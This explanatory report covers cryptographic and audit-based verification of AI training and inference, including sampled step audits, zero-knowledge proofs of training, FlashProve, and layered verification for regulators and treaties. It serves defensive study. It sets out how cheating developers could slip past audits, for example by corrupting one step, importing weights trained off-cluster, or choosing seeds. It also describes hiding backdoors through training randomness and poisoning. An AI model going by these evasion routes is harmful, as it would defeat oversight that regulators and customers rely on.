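To keep the company from predicting the sample, the auditor picks a random number, the *audit seed*, before training starts and publishes a commitment to it. When training ends, the auditor signs the last digest in the company's chain, which fixes the record. The auditor reveals the seed only after signing, and a public formula turns it into a list of steps, layers and entries to check. The commitment also protects the company, because the auditor cannot switch to a different seed after seeing the record.

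If the company cannot supply the data for a sampled step, the auditor rejects the run. Sampling another step instead would let the company hide any step in which it had cheated by claiming to have lost the data.

This rule can also hurt an honest company. In the basic design, the company keeps copies of the weights for only the latest 100 steps, but the auditor samples steps from the whole run. Copies for a million steps would fill 810,000 terabytes. The company could instead save occasional checkpoints and retrain from the nearest one, as long as retraining reproduces the weights bit for bit. Another option is to divide the run into short windows, each with its own seed, and check each window before the company deletes its data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that their error bound does not apply to that version.

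### The completeness and soundness statements

| | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Follows its committed procedure and keeps the data the auditor may ask for | May do anything within its computing power |
| Other conditions | Repeating a step always gives exactly the same bits, and the auditor reveals the committed seed | The hashes, signatures and proof system are secure, and the tap works as intended |
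| Conclusion | The auditor accepts, except with negligible probability | The auditor accepts an incorrect run with probability at most equal to a sum of errors |

Sampling does not weaken completeness. If every step is correct, so is every selection of steps.

The condition about identical bits is harder to meet. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting a fault, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such events in a run of this size. If an honest company repeats an affected step on a healthy chip, the correct result will not match the digest of the wrong one. If each event affects a different step of a million-step run, an audit of 1,000 steps would have about a 10% to 63% chance of including at least one affected step. The completeness statement would still be true, because it does not cover faulty hardware. A dishonest company could also claim that deliberate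 changes were faults, and the proposal lists telling the two apart as an open problem.

The soundness statement adds up five main sources of error:

1. *Commitments.* The company finds a second set of data with the same digest and swaps it in.
2. *Checks within a step.* The auditor picks a corrupted step but looks at the wrong layers or entries.
3. *Step sampling.* The auditor picks no corrupted step at all.
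4. *Proofs.* The zkVM's verifier accepts a false proof.
5. *The seed.* The company predicts the seed, or the auditor manages to reveal a different one from the one committed.

Two small corrections cover the formula that turns the seed into a sample and the chance that somebody forges the auditor's signature.

With standard cryptography, the errors from commitments, proofs and the seed should be tiny. The chance of missing a fault within a step depends on how thoroughly the auditor checks that step. If only one of 126 layers is wrong and the auditor checks ten at random, the audit misses it about 92% of the time. Checking every layer removes that risk, though the auditor still samples entries within each layer, and the largest source of error is then the sampling of steps.

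### What 1,000 checks can miss

If the company corrupted a share *a* of the steps and the auditor checks *k* steps at random, the chance of missing every corrupted step is about

(1 − a)ᵏ

For a run of a million steps, this gives:

| Corrupted steps | Share of the run | Chance that 1,000 checks miss them all | Checks needed to reduce that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | practically zero | 44 |
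| 10,000 | 1% | 0.004% | about 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | about 4,600 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90% | about 45,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 990,000 |

For 10,000 corrupted steps, the chance of missing them is about 0.00004. For a single one, checking 1,000 steps barely helps.

A longer run needs more checks only if corrupted steps make up a smaller share of it. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for records of network traffic and calculate that 3,200 checks detect a 0.1% share of false records with 96% probability, however many records there are. A fixed number of corrupted steps is therefore harder to detect in a longer run. In a run of 100,000 steps, 1,000 corrupted steps are 1% of the total, and 1,000 checks would almost certainly find at least one. In a run of a million steps, they are only 0.1%, and 1,000 checks would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

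If all 1,000 checks succeed, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the company corrupted less than 0.3% of the steps. In a million-step run, the company could still have corrupted almost 3,000 steps.

Cheating to save money usually affects many steps. A provider who wants to save 1% of the cost by skipping work has to skip about 1% of the steps, or parts of a larger number of steps. Training on a large undeclared collection of text also affects many steps, because it takes many batches.

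A prover who cheats to change how the model behaves may need to alter only a few batches. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, which reports that attackers need a near-constant number of poisoned examples to corrupt a language model, regardless of dataset size. If those examples fit into a few batches, a random audit of a long run will probably miss them.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that random checks are suitable against a covert party because a single discovery exposes it. How strongly they deter such a party depends on how many steps it needs to corrupt. By Aumann and Lindell's definition, 1,000 checks in a million-step run give a deterrence factor of only about 0.001, because the audit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a party that corrupts only one step.

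### The claim about compute limits

The main text of the proposal claims that a company that commits in advance to a limit on training computation cannot exceed it "unless breaking the soundness property of the proof". But the appendix describes the same scheme as "detection-grade" and notes that an audit catches a single carefully placed bad step with a probability of only about *k* divided by the number of steps.

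The main text relies on the running counter of each step's operations. The checking program calculates this count from the company's specification rather than measuring what the chips did, and in a sampled audit most steps have no proof. The counter therefore shows only that the *declared* work stays under the limit. The auditor needs other evidence that there was no undeclared work.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this evidence is easier to get than evidence about training in general, because extra computation leaves large traces:

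- **A wider model** has larger weight matrices than the company declared. Its digests have a different structure, so checking a single initial weight can reveal the difference.
- **A deeper model** has undeclared layers. The gradients do not match the declared model, and the machines exchange more data than they should.
- **Extra data** show up as batches that are not in the committed collection. If the company used ten times as much data as it declared, two random checks would reveal this with 99% probability. For twice as much data the auditor needs seven checks, and for 10% more, 49.
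- **Extra steps** make the machines communicate more often. The auditor only has to compare the tap's count with the declared number of steps.

They estimate that an audit aimed at these four cases would cost $15,000 to $25,000. They think guarding against cheating in general requires checking 500 to 1,000 full steps, which would cost $7 million to $14 million.

This is a good argument about extra work within the monitored run, but it does not cover a company that does extra training on another cluster, without a tap, and brings the resulting weights into the declared run in a single step. The model would have the declared size, and the tap would count the declared number of steps. Only one step would break the rules, so checking 1,000 of a million steps at random would miss it 99.9% of the time. Proof-of-Learning checks the largest changes first to catch breaks like this, but an auditor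 who sees only digests cannot tell how much the weights changed. The strong claim would need a proof of every step, or some other way to find the one that breaks the rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a formal analysis could reveal exceptions to their four cases.

### Cost estimates for an unbuilt system

The proposal estimates that its system, which nobody has built, would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that would come from making the hardware round identically every time. The estimate for this part is based on tests with a seven-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, where training slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%. The estimate for hashing, 0.5% to 1.5%, assumes more efficient software than the tested version, which added as much as 3.3%.

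The system also depends on a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of a step that calculates the gradients, for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. When they wrote, nobody had produced such a proof. They call this the riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

The low cost and the low error rate given for the auditing come from different audits. The audit in the summary costs about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the training budget, but it includes only ten full-step checks, along with 10,600 smaller ones, most of which test a single operation. The 0.00004 chance of missing a cheat assumes 1,000 thoroughly checked steps, which would cost about $14 million.

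The cheaper audit works well if every operation in the corrupted steps is wrong. If 1% of steps were corrupted this way, the 10,000 smallest checks would almost certainly find an error. But a step of this model contains about 2,600 large matrix products. If only one product were wrong in each corrupted step, the whole $326,000 audit would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding an error, assuming the auditor chose every check at random.

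### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses*, from September 2026, checks a sample of updates during the run. A protected program on the trainer's machine records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch for each update. It hashes this record to decide whether to replay the update. In the performance tests, it replayed 1% of updates. The trainer cannot limit its cheating to updates that won't be replayed, because the program chooses after the fingerprints are fixed. The program replays an update while the data are still at hand, so the trainer does not have to store old weights for an audit at the end.

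Completeness is perfect, and the soundness error depends on the number of invalid updates. If each invalid update escapes detection with probability at most *e*, then all *n* escape with probability at most *e*ⁿ.

Suppose a replay always exposes an invalid update. If the program replays 1% of updates, *e* is 0.99. A trainer with one invalid update escapes 99% of the time, one with 100 escapes 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 escapes with probability 0.00004. The last figure is the same as in the earlier audit, where the auditor checked 1,000 steps and 1% were bad, because both calculations raise 0.99 to the power of 1,000.

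A trainer could improve these odds by restarting whenever the program picked an invalid update. With 460 invalid updates, about one attempt in a hundred would succeed. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register one attempt per run and treat an abandoned run as a rejection.

The theorem guarantees much less than these figures suggest, because a replay does not always expose an invalid update. The program compares fingerprints of the weights, and different weights can have the same fingerprint. Suppose the fingerprint of three weights were their sum. Changing one weight would change the sum, but raising one and lowering another by the same amount would not. The real fingerprint combines the weights in many ways at once, so a change has to affect many weights to leave the fingerprint the same.

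For an invisible change, the theorem relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the change affected 100 of two billion weights, a replay would catch it with probability 1 in 20 million. Only 1% of updates are replayed, so the guaranteed chance of detection is 1 in 2 billion per update. Even over thousands of invalid updates, the guaranteed chance of catching at least one would remain tiny.

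Experiments suggest that such changes are hard to exploit. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behavior on selected text while keeping its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint exposed every attempt they report. Like the tests in *OVIG*, these cover only particular attacks. Their tests with undeclared data also spread the changes evenly across the run, so they do not show how well the system would detect a cheat concentrated in one update.

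The measured overhead was at most 1.19 times the running time and 1.11 times the memory on models with up to two billion weights. These figures come from a working system, while those for the frontier proposal are estimates. But the measured version has weaker protection than the theorem, which assumes a cryptographically secure link to the protected program, for example through a zkVM. To save time, the measured version instead relies on obfuscated code and assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with it.

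The trainer controls the machine that runs this program, so the assumption is demanding. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a valid record of a run with undeclared data, and it failed. They did not commission a full security audit, and they do not claim the obfuscation would withstand every attack.

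## What an accepted proof of training states

Replay checks and sampled audits leave some doubt about whether the company did the declared computation. If a future proof system removed that doubt by never passing a false statement, a regulator who accepted a proof would know that the statement was true, along with anything that follows from it. Every other question about the model would remain open, so what the regulator learns would depend on exactly which statement was proved.

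### The relation behind a proof of training

Cryptographers describe a statement and its witness with a *relation*, a list of conditions that the public and private information must meet together. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), treat the learning algorithm as a function C that takes the training data and some random numbers and returns a model:

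model = C(data, rand)

The training algorithm C is public, including its learning rate and number of steps. The verifier sees only commitments to the data, the random numbers and the model. The random numbers may determine the initial weights or the order of the data. An accepted proof establishes that running C on the committed data and random numbers gives exactly the committed model.

Take a model with a single weight w that starts at 0. For each data point (x, y), the algorithm adds 0.1 × (y − wx)x to the weight. With the data (1, 2) and (2, 5) in that order, the weight becomes 0.2 and then 1.12. In the opposite order, it becomes 1 and then 1.10. If the company has committed to the first order, the statement is true for a weight of 1.12 and false for 1.10.

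Garg and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Training on 262,144 records of 1,024 numbers each took about one second. Proving the training took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. Most of that time went into checks on the data, and the company could reuse those checks for another model trained on the same records. Verifying the proof took less than half a minute.

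Melissaris and colleagues use almost the same relation for the decision trees in ZKBoost:

M = TrainXGB(D)

M is the committed model and D is the committed dataset. The relation includes no random numbers because this version of the training always produces the same trees from the same data. The prover sends every record through the finished trees, adds up the quantities that guided the training, and shows that each split was the best one available, so it doesn't have to repeat the training in its original order. The paper proves that a model passes these checks if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it. This works because the finished trees contain every choice the algorithm made, whereas a neural network's final weights do not include its earlier weights.

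Even in a sound proof system, the equations may fail to describe the training correctly. Proof systems often do arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so large numbers wrap around. Suppose a program divides 12 by 5 and checks the answer with the equation 12 = 5 × quotient + remainder, modulo 101. The correct answer, 2 with remainder 2, passes, but so does 83 with remainder 1, because 5 × 83 + 1 is 416, which leaves 12 when divided by 101. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a malicious prover could use such overflows to pass off a model that the training never produced. They therefore add range checks, which in this example would limit the quotient to at most 19.

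### A score instead of a training run

Liang and colleagues call zkLLMPoT a proof of training for language models, but there is no training in its relation:

v = L(f(θ, S))

Here θ denotes the committed weights, S the texts the auditor chose, f the model's calculation, L a scoring rule and v the score. The auditor fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores before the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the texts only after that commitment, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them.

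A company that had stolen the weights, or trained them on forbidden data, could prove the same score. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating a proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. Garg and colleagues had already criticized an earlier system for proving only that a model was accurate, arguing that some requirements, such as fairness and privacy, can depend on how the company trained it.

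| System | Kind of model | What an accepted proof establishes | Could a model trained on undeclared data pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | model = C(data, rand) | Only if the declared data give the same model |
| ZKBoost | Decision trees | M = TrainXGB(D) | Only if the declared data give the same model |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models | v = L(f(θ, S)) | Yes, if its score is acceptable |

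Liang and colleagues chose the narrower relation because full proofs of training take so long. For each step, the prover must cover the pass through the network, the gradient calculation and the weight update. They cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs 882 seconds to prove one step for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Another 2024 system took about 100 hours to certify that a classifier with only 41,000 weights had been trained with a privacy-protecting method. The number of weights is a poor predictor of proving time, though, since Sun and colleagues' method was far faster on a different network about the size of VGG-11.

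Scoring a finished model takes the same time however long its training lasted. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds. They measured the main operations separately on artificial inputs, estimated some of them from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results, so the figure is not the running time of a complete proof. Committing to the weights would add roughly half an hour, once per model. The 131 seconds cover one text, and at the same rate 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours.

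For some customers, a score is more useful than a proof of training. Suppose a hospital pays a provider to adapt a language model to medical text. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, such adaptation reduced a model's prediction error on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. If the hospital sets a limit of 1.1 and chooses the test texts after the provider has committed to the weights, an accepted proof of the score shows that the model meets the limit on those texts. The hospital may not care how the provider achieved this. But in the same published results, the error on the original kind of text rose from 1.19 to 1.63, and a proof about medical text would not show a similar rise in the hospital's model.

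### Data with a false description

Suppose a company says it trained a model only on licensed newspaper articles. A proof of training establishes that the model results from the committed files, but not that the files are licensed articles. In the one-weight example, the weight would be 1.12 whether the point (2, 5) was measured or made up. Garg and colleagues' definition assumes that the trainer commits to the data honestly.

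Evidence about the origin of the data has to come from outside the company. Garg and colleagues suggest that the source could sign the data. The company would then prove that it has valid signatures for everything in the commitment, which takes far less computation than proving the training. If a newspaper signed each article separately, the company could still leave some out. A single signature on the whole collection would prevent this, as long as the company had to use all of it.

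The company can also prove facts about the committed data without revealing the data. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining a proof of training with a proof that the data come from an approved source or contain no protected text. The wording of the second statement also matters, because a company could change one comma in its copy of a novel and then prove that none of its files is identical to the novel.

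### A run that nobody declared

A company could train a small model as declared and prove it, then train a much larger one in the same data center without declaring it. If the regulator wants to limit the company's total training, it also needs to know that the declared runs are the only ones. A proof about one model cannot show this, because its statement would be true whatever else the company did.

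This evidence has to come from the hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting it with network taps, partly to tell whether machines were training a model or answering users. Such monitoring covers only the data centers that the regulator knows about.

The company could also use weights from an undeclared run in a declared one. A proof of every training step would expose a switch partway through, but the company could still start from those weights if it can choose its own initial weights. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to generate its initial weights from a random seed using a public formula.

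### A seed picked after many tries

If the company picks the seed, it can train many times and commit only to the attempt it likes best. In the one-weight example, it can get either 1.12 or 1.10 by choosing the order of the data, and either result satisfies the relation. Suppose 5% of seeds produce a lending model that passes a fairness test by luck. A company that tries 60 seeds has about a 95% chance of getting at least one model that passes. A regulator who treats the result as typical assumes that nobody selected the seed for its effect.

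Some training procedures depend on this assumption to serve their purpose. Differentially private training adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. The privacy guarantee follows from the procedure itself, so a proof of training could fully answer the regulator's question, but only if the noise is really random. A trainer that controls the random numbers may also be able to hide a backdoor in the model. Garg and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and others, who showed that, for a simple kind of model, a trainer can do this while following the training algorithm and tampering only with its random numbers.

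Garg and colleagues point out that the verifier can generate the random numbers instead. The company should commit to its data first, because otherwise it could try many small changes to the data in place of many seeds. The company could also abandon a run whose result it disliked and ask for a new seed, so the verifier needs to record every seed it issues, much as Liu and Sharma's verifier registers each attempt.

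### A proof about a rounded copy

Proving floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation, so designers often change the model or its training procedure first. Logistic regression normally uses a smooth curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability. Garg and colleagues replaced the curve with three straight lines. At an input of 0.4, the curve gives 0.60 and the replacement gives 0.90, although they cite evidence that such changes have little effect on a model's accuracy. Melissaris and colleagues changed the arithmetic of XGBoost and came within 1% of the standard version's accuracy on three datasets. Liang and colleagues prove the score of a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers.

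If the company releases a model it trained in the ordinary way, the proof is about a different model. The regulator has to assume that the two behave alike, and similar accuracy is only weak evidence of that. Suppose one lending model decides 90% of 10,000 applications correctly and another decides 89% correctly. If they never make a mistake on the same application, they disagree on 2,100 applications.

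An auditor could measure the disagreement by running both models on inputs chosen after the company has committed to both. A simpler option is for the company to release the exact model that the proof is about. This is a reasonable demand for decision trees because the loss of accuracy is small.

### A different model in service

A company could prove that it trained one model properly and then use another to serve its customers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions *fairwashing*, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one for everyone else. The proof of training would still be valid, because it doesn't cover which model the company uses to serve customers.

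Linking a reply to the declared training also requires a *proof of inference*, which establishes that a committed model gives a certain reply to a certain input. Garg and colleagues note that this proof can use the same commitment as a proof of training. Together, the two proofs establish that a model with the declared training produces that reply to that input.

Proofs about a model's performance need the same link. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, argue that a proved test score is enough to confirm a scientific result but not to show which model a service is using. Their scheme lets customers who have received a reply challenge the provider to prove that it came from the tested model. Each proof covers only one reply, but random challenges provide evidence about the others. If a provider uses a different model for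 5% of its replies and customers challenge 100 at random, the chance that they miss every substitution is about 0.6%.

A provider could still pass a challenge if the cheaper model happened to give the same reply as the committed one, but the customer would then have received the right reply.

### FlashProve

FlashProve is the most advanced example of a proof of inference for a large language model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons a customer might receive a reply from the wrong model. A routing service may have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker may have tampered with the reply. The customer cannot reliably detect either from the text alone.

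The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then prove individual requests without revealing the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second when it handles 24 requests together, and about 17 when it handles one at a time. According to Pogorelec, the proof of a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. A customer can check it in 21 seconds on a single CPU thread.

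Proving the replies took the provider 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing them with ordinary software, depending on how busy that software was. Few services could do this for every reply. If customers challenged one reply in a thousand, proofs would add about 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists several limits:

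- The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than commercial models do.
- It proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic.
- It covers only *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Many services pick among likely tokens at random.
- The proof comes after the reply, so a customer may already have acted on a false one.
- Despite the formal proofs in Lean, there is no formal guarantee that the fast verifier matches the protocol on paper.

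The whole-number arithmetic could also prevent an honest provider from proving a reply that came from its model. If the provider serves the ordinary floating-point version, rounding may occasionally change which token is most likely, and the provider would then be unable to prove the reply. Serving the whole-number version would avoid this.

Published accounts differ on how much of a reply one proof covers. Razzaq describes a proof that the committed model produced the tokens of the reply. Radar Digital reports that each proof in the tests covered a single token, calculated from a context of 1,024 tokens. If a proof covers only one token, a customer would need 200 proofs to check a reply of 200 tokens, and the work required would be much greater than the headline figures.

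A regulator could use such proofs to check that a company serves only approved models, which is one of the uses Anthropic proposes. But the proofs link a reply only to a commitment. To link the reply to the training as well, the company would need a proof of training for the same weights, and as of June 2026 nobody had produced one for a full language model.

### A cheaper check on replies

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, simple units that each combine values from earlier units. The provider commits to every neuron's value. The verifier then picks an output neuron at random and recalculates its value from the values that feed into it. It picks one of those at random, checks it the same way, and continues until it reaches the network's input.

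Suppose two values, 3 and 4, feed into a neuron with weights 2 and −1, and the neuron leaves positive sums unchanged. Its value should be 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the verifier rejects if the provider has recorded 5.

Checking isolated neurons at random works less well than checking a path from output to input. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, discrepancies typically appeared only in the late layers, so a check of an early neuron would often pass even if the output was wrong. Such a path includes every layer and ends at the customer's own input, which the provider cannot change.

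This speed comes with a weaker guarantee than full soundness. Anchuri and colleagues' formal framework provides only *other-model soundness*, which means that the customer can detect a provider that used a model with substantially different behavior. Even this guarantee depends on statistical properties of neural networks that they confirmed by experiment. In their tests, models with very different behavior never passed. Several more direct ways of forging the values also failed, but as with *OVIG*'s tests, other methods might still succeed.

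The guarantee does not cover a provider that alters its model only slightly, for example to change the answer to one particular question. The check also reveals information about the model, so it is not zero-knowledge. It is a reasonable choice for a customer mainly worried that the provider might substitute a much cheaper model, especially since repeated queries increase the chance of detecting the substitution.

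If a customer sends the same question to two providers and at least one is honest, the customer can use a second protocol by Anchuri and colleagues to determine which reply is correct. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly constant number of rounds.

### A harmful model from a correct run

Even if the data are genuine, there was only one run, the verifier supplied the seed, and every customer gets replies from the exact model covered by the proof, the model might still reject qualified borrowers from one group or help a user plan a crime. To rule this out, a regulator would need to know that the declared procedure always produces a model that behaves acceptably. The relation doesn't establish this, because it would hold equally for a harmful model.

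The evidence has to come from tests of the finished model, and zkLLMPoT's relation is more useful for these than a proof of training. The auditor can choose a scoring rule that compares the model's errors for two groups of people, or one that measures how it responds to harmful requests. If the company commits to the weights before seeing the auditor's examples, it cannot adjust them to do well on those examples.

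The auditor also has to ask for the right score. South and colleagues warn that an overall figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a face-recognition system is right for 99% of the people in a group that makes up nine tenths of the test, but for only 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, and the company can prove this figure truthfully without revealing the difference. An auditor worried about bias should ask for a separate score for each group.

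Even a correct test score covers only the inputs tested. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, and a perfectly sound proof of the test result does not reduce that chance.

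## Verifiable training as evidence for regulators and contract partners

How strong a proof of training needs to be depends on who supplies it and what that party could gain from a false claim. Researchers have proposed using these proofs for four main purposes: enforcing legal thresholds for computing power, checking that states comply with agreements between them, checking that customers got the training they paid for, and certifying that training protected people's private data.

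### Four uses and their provers

Developers themselves report whether a model exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notification must include the developer's estimate of the computation and the method behind it.

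Here, the developer is the prover. If it reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵, it avoids the extra duties for models above the threshold. These duties include taking steps to ensure the model's safety and security, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A large company with a reputation to protect may behave like a covert party, while a struggling one may take bigger risks. The regulator receives notifications from both and cannot tell them apart in advance, so it should plan for a malicious developer.

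The legal total also covers more than one training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts pre-training, the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning before release. If pre-training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and generating synthetic data took another 2 × 10²⁴, the model exceeds the threshold, even though a proof could correctly show that pre-training alone stayed below it.

In an agreement between states, the prover may be a company or a government. A state that secretly trains a stronger model while its rivals hold back could gain a strategic advantage. It can also pressure suppliers and employees, so the other states should assume a malicious prover with very large resources. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a working verification method must exist before negotiations begin. They contrast the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which has inspections, with the Biological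 Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime. Proofs about computation could support only part of an agreement to halt AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a lasting halt must also cover algorithms and data, because progress in one area can offset limits on another.

When a customer pays for training, the prover is the provider that runs it. The provider can save money by skipping work, or plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs. *OVIG* assumes that the provider is rational, which fits a provider that wants to cut its electricity bill. But somebody else might pay the provider far more than the training fee to plant a backdoor, and the customer has to consider that too.

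The fourth use concerns differentially private training. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a company that trains on its users' records and has to convince a regulator that it applied differential privacy. The noise that protects the users also makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out. In one of their tests, an image classifier was right 92.4% of the time without the noise and 53.5% with a strict version of the protection. A company that wants only accuracy fits the rational model, but if the regulator is concerned that the company may want to extract a particular person's data, the regulator should assume a malicious trainer.

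### The case for assuming a malicious prover

In all four cases, the verifier asks for evidence because the prover's word is not enough. The EU already has the developer's word in its compute estimate. A proof with only a completeness guarantee would add nothing to that estimate, because the guarantee depends on the developer acting honestly, which is what is in question.

Soundness against malicious provers does not depend on the prover behaving honestly. It also covers covert and rational provers, since a malicious prover can do anything they can. The regulator therefore doesn't have to judge the company's motives, which can change. A company that reported its last model honestly may have new owners or be short of cash by the time it trains the next one.

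The main objection is that nobody can yet prove every step of a frontier training run at an acceptable cost. If regulators accepted nothing less, they would have to keep relying on developers' reports. Weaker evidence could still be useful if it catches mistakes, adds to other evidence, or makes cheating too risky.

### Honest mistakes and lasting records

A check that any determined cheat could pass might still catch accidental errors. For example, a developer may forget to count the computation used to produce synthetic data. Privacy protection can also fail by accident. Ge and colleagues cite a report that one component of Apple's privacy system was configured with the protection switched off.

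Careful companies have their own reason to want such checks. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for negligent as well as intentional violations, and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Records are useful even if nobody can verify them at the time. If a developer commits to a list of its training runs and an employee later reveals a run that is not on the list, the developer can no longer claim that it had declared that run all along. A verifier can also treat a refusal to produce records as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state does not cooperate.

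These are good reasons to require records and simple checks, but passing the checks is not good evidence against fraud. The false list in this example would have passed until the employee came forward.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, develops the idea that several imperfect methods can support one another. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and concerns the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. To verify that such use complies with an agreement, a verifier has to establish four things:

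1. The declared training and use of models happened as described.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
3. The known data centers did no other large-scale AI work.
4. There are no hidden data centers that could break the rules.

A proof of training helps mainly with the first. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which would address all four:

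- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, combined with replay checks on separate computers
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

A violator will usually choose the kind of violation least likely to be detected. Suppose one layer would detect the four kinds of violation with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 20%. A state that wants to avoid detection would build a hidden data center, which has only a 20% risk of being detected. A perfect proof of training would raise the first figure to 100%, but the risk for a hidden data center would still be 20%.

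A second layer would help more. If a whistleblower program had an independent 50% chance of exposing any violation, the chance of missing a hidden data center would fall from 80% to 40%. The paper warns that this calculation doesn't account for violators who combine several small violations of different kinds.

The whistleblower layer is stronger when more people know about the violation. By the paper's count, GPT-4 had 287 named contributors, not including Microsoft staff, and Google's Gemini had 1,254. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, a group of 287 would expose it about 94% of the time, but a group of ten only about 10%. A violator would try to use a small group of loyal people, and automating AI research could make such groups even smaller.

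Whistleblowers can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, since somebody has to tamper with the chips or sensors. But if the same loyal team can do all the tampering, the layers may fail together, and the calculation above would overstate the protection. According to the paper, violators could probably get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

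Layers still need soundness when they are combined, because each contributes only as much as its chance of catching a prover who is trying to evade it. A check that every cheating prover can pass does not raise the total chance of detection. A soundness error of 50% may be acceptable in a layer, but the verifier needs some basis for that figure.

### When honesty pays

A regulator can also try to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a company gains G if it cheats successfully. If the regulator detects the cheating, the company loses this gain and pays a penalty F. With a detection probability of p, cheating brings an average gain of (1 − p)G and an average penalty of pF. Honesty pays when

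pF > (1 − p)G

| Detection probability | The penalty must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |
| 0.1% | 999 times the gain |

The last row applies to an audit that checks 1,000 steps of a million-step run in which only one step is corrupt. If that step is worth €10 million to the company, the penalty has to be almost €10 billion.

EU law does not allow fines of that size for most companies. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At a detection probability of 0.1%, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million, which would deter only gains below about €600,000. For a company with a turnover of €500 million or less, the maximum is €15 million, which would deter only gains below about €15,000.

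If the gain is €50 million, the regulator needs a detection probability above 7.7% for the larger company and 77% for the smaller one. For a 7.7% chance of finding one corrupt step in a run of 100,000, an auditor would need to check about 7,700 steps. At the earlier estimate of $14,000 per step, that would cost about $108 million, more than the training.

These figures assume the maximum fine. The European Commission has to give the company a hearing, consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel it. The power to enforce these rules dates only from August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

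But a company that gets caught may also lose customers and investors, so F can be much larger than the fine. Whistleblowers can also raise p. In the earlier example, a group of ten had about a 10% chance of exposing a violation. Adding this to an audit with a 0.1% chance of detection reduces the necessary penalty from 999 times the gain to about nine times.

A covert or rational model of the prover can be enough if cheating requires many steps or many people, as it would if a company trained on twice the data it declared. It offers much less protection if one corrupt step can bring a large gain. Even the rational model requires a limit on how often cheating goes undetected. That limit is a soundness claim with a larger permitted error, and a completeness guarantee does not provide it.

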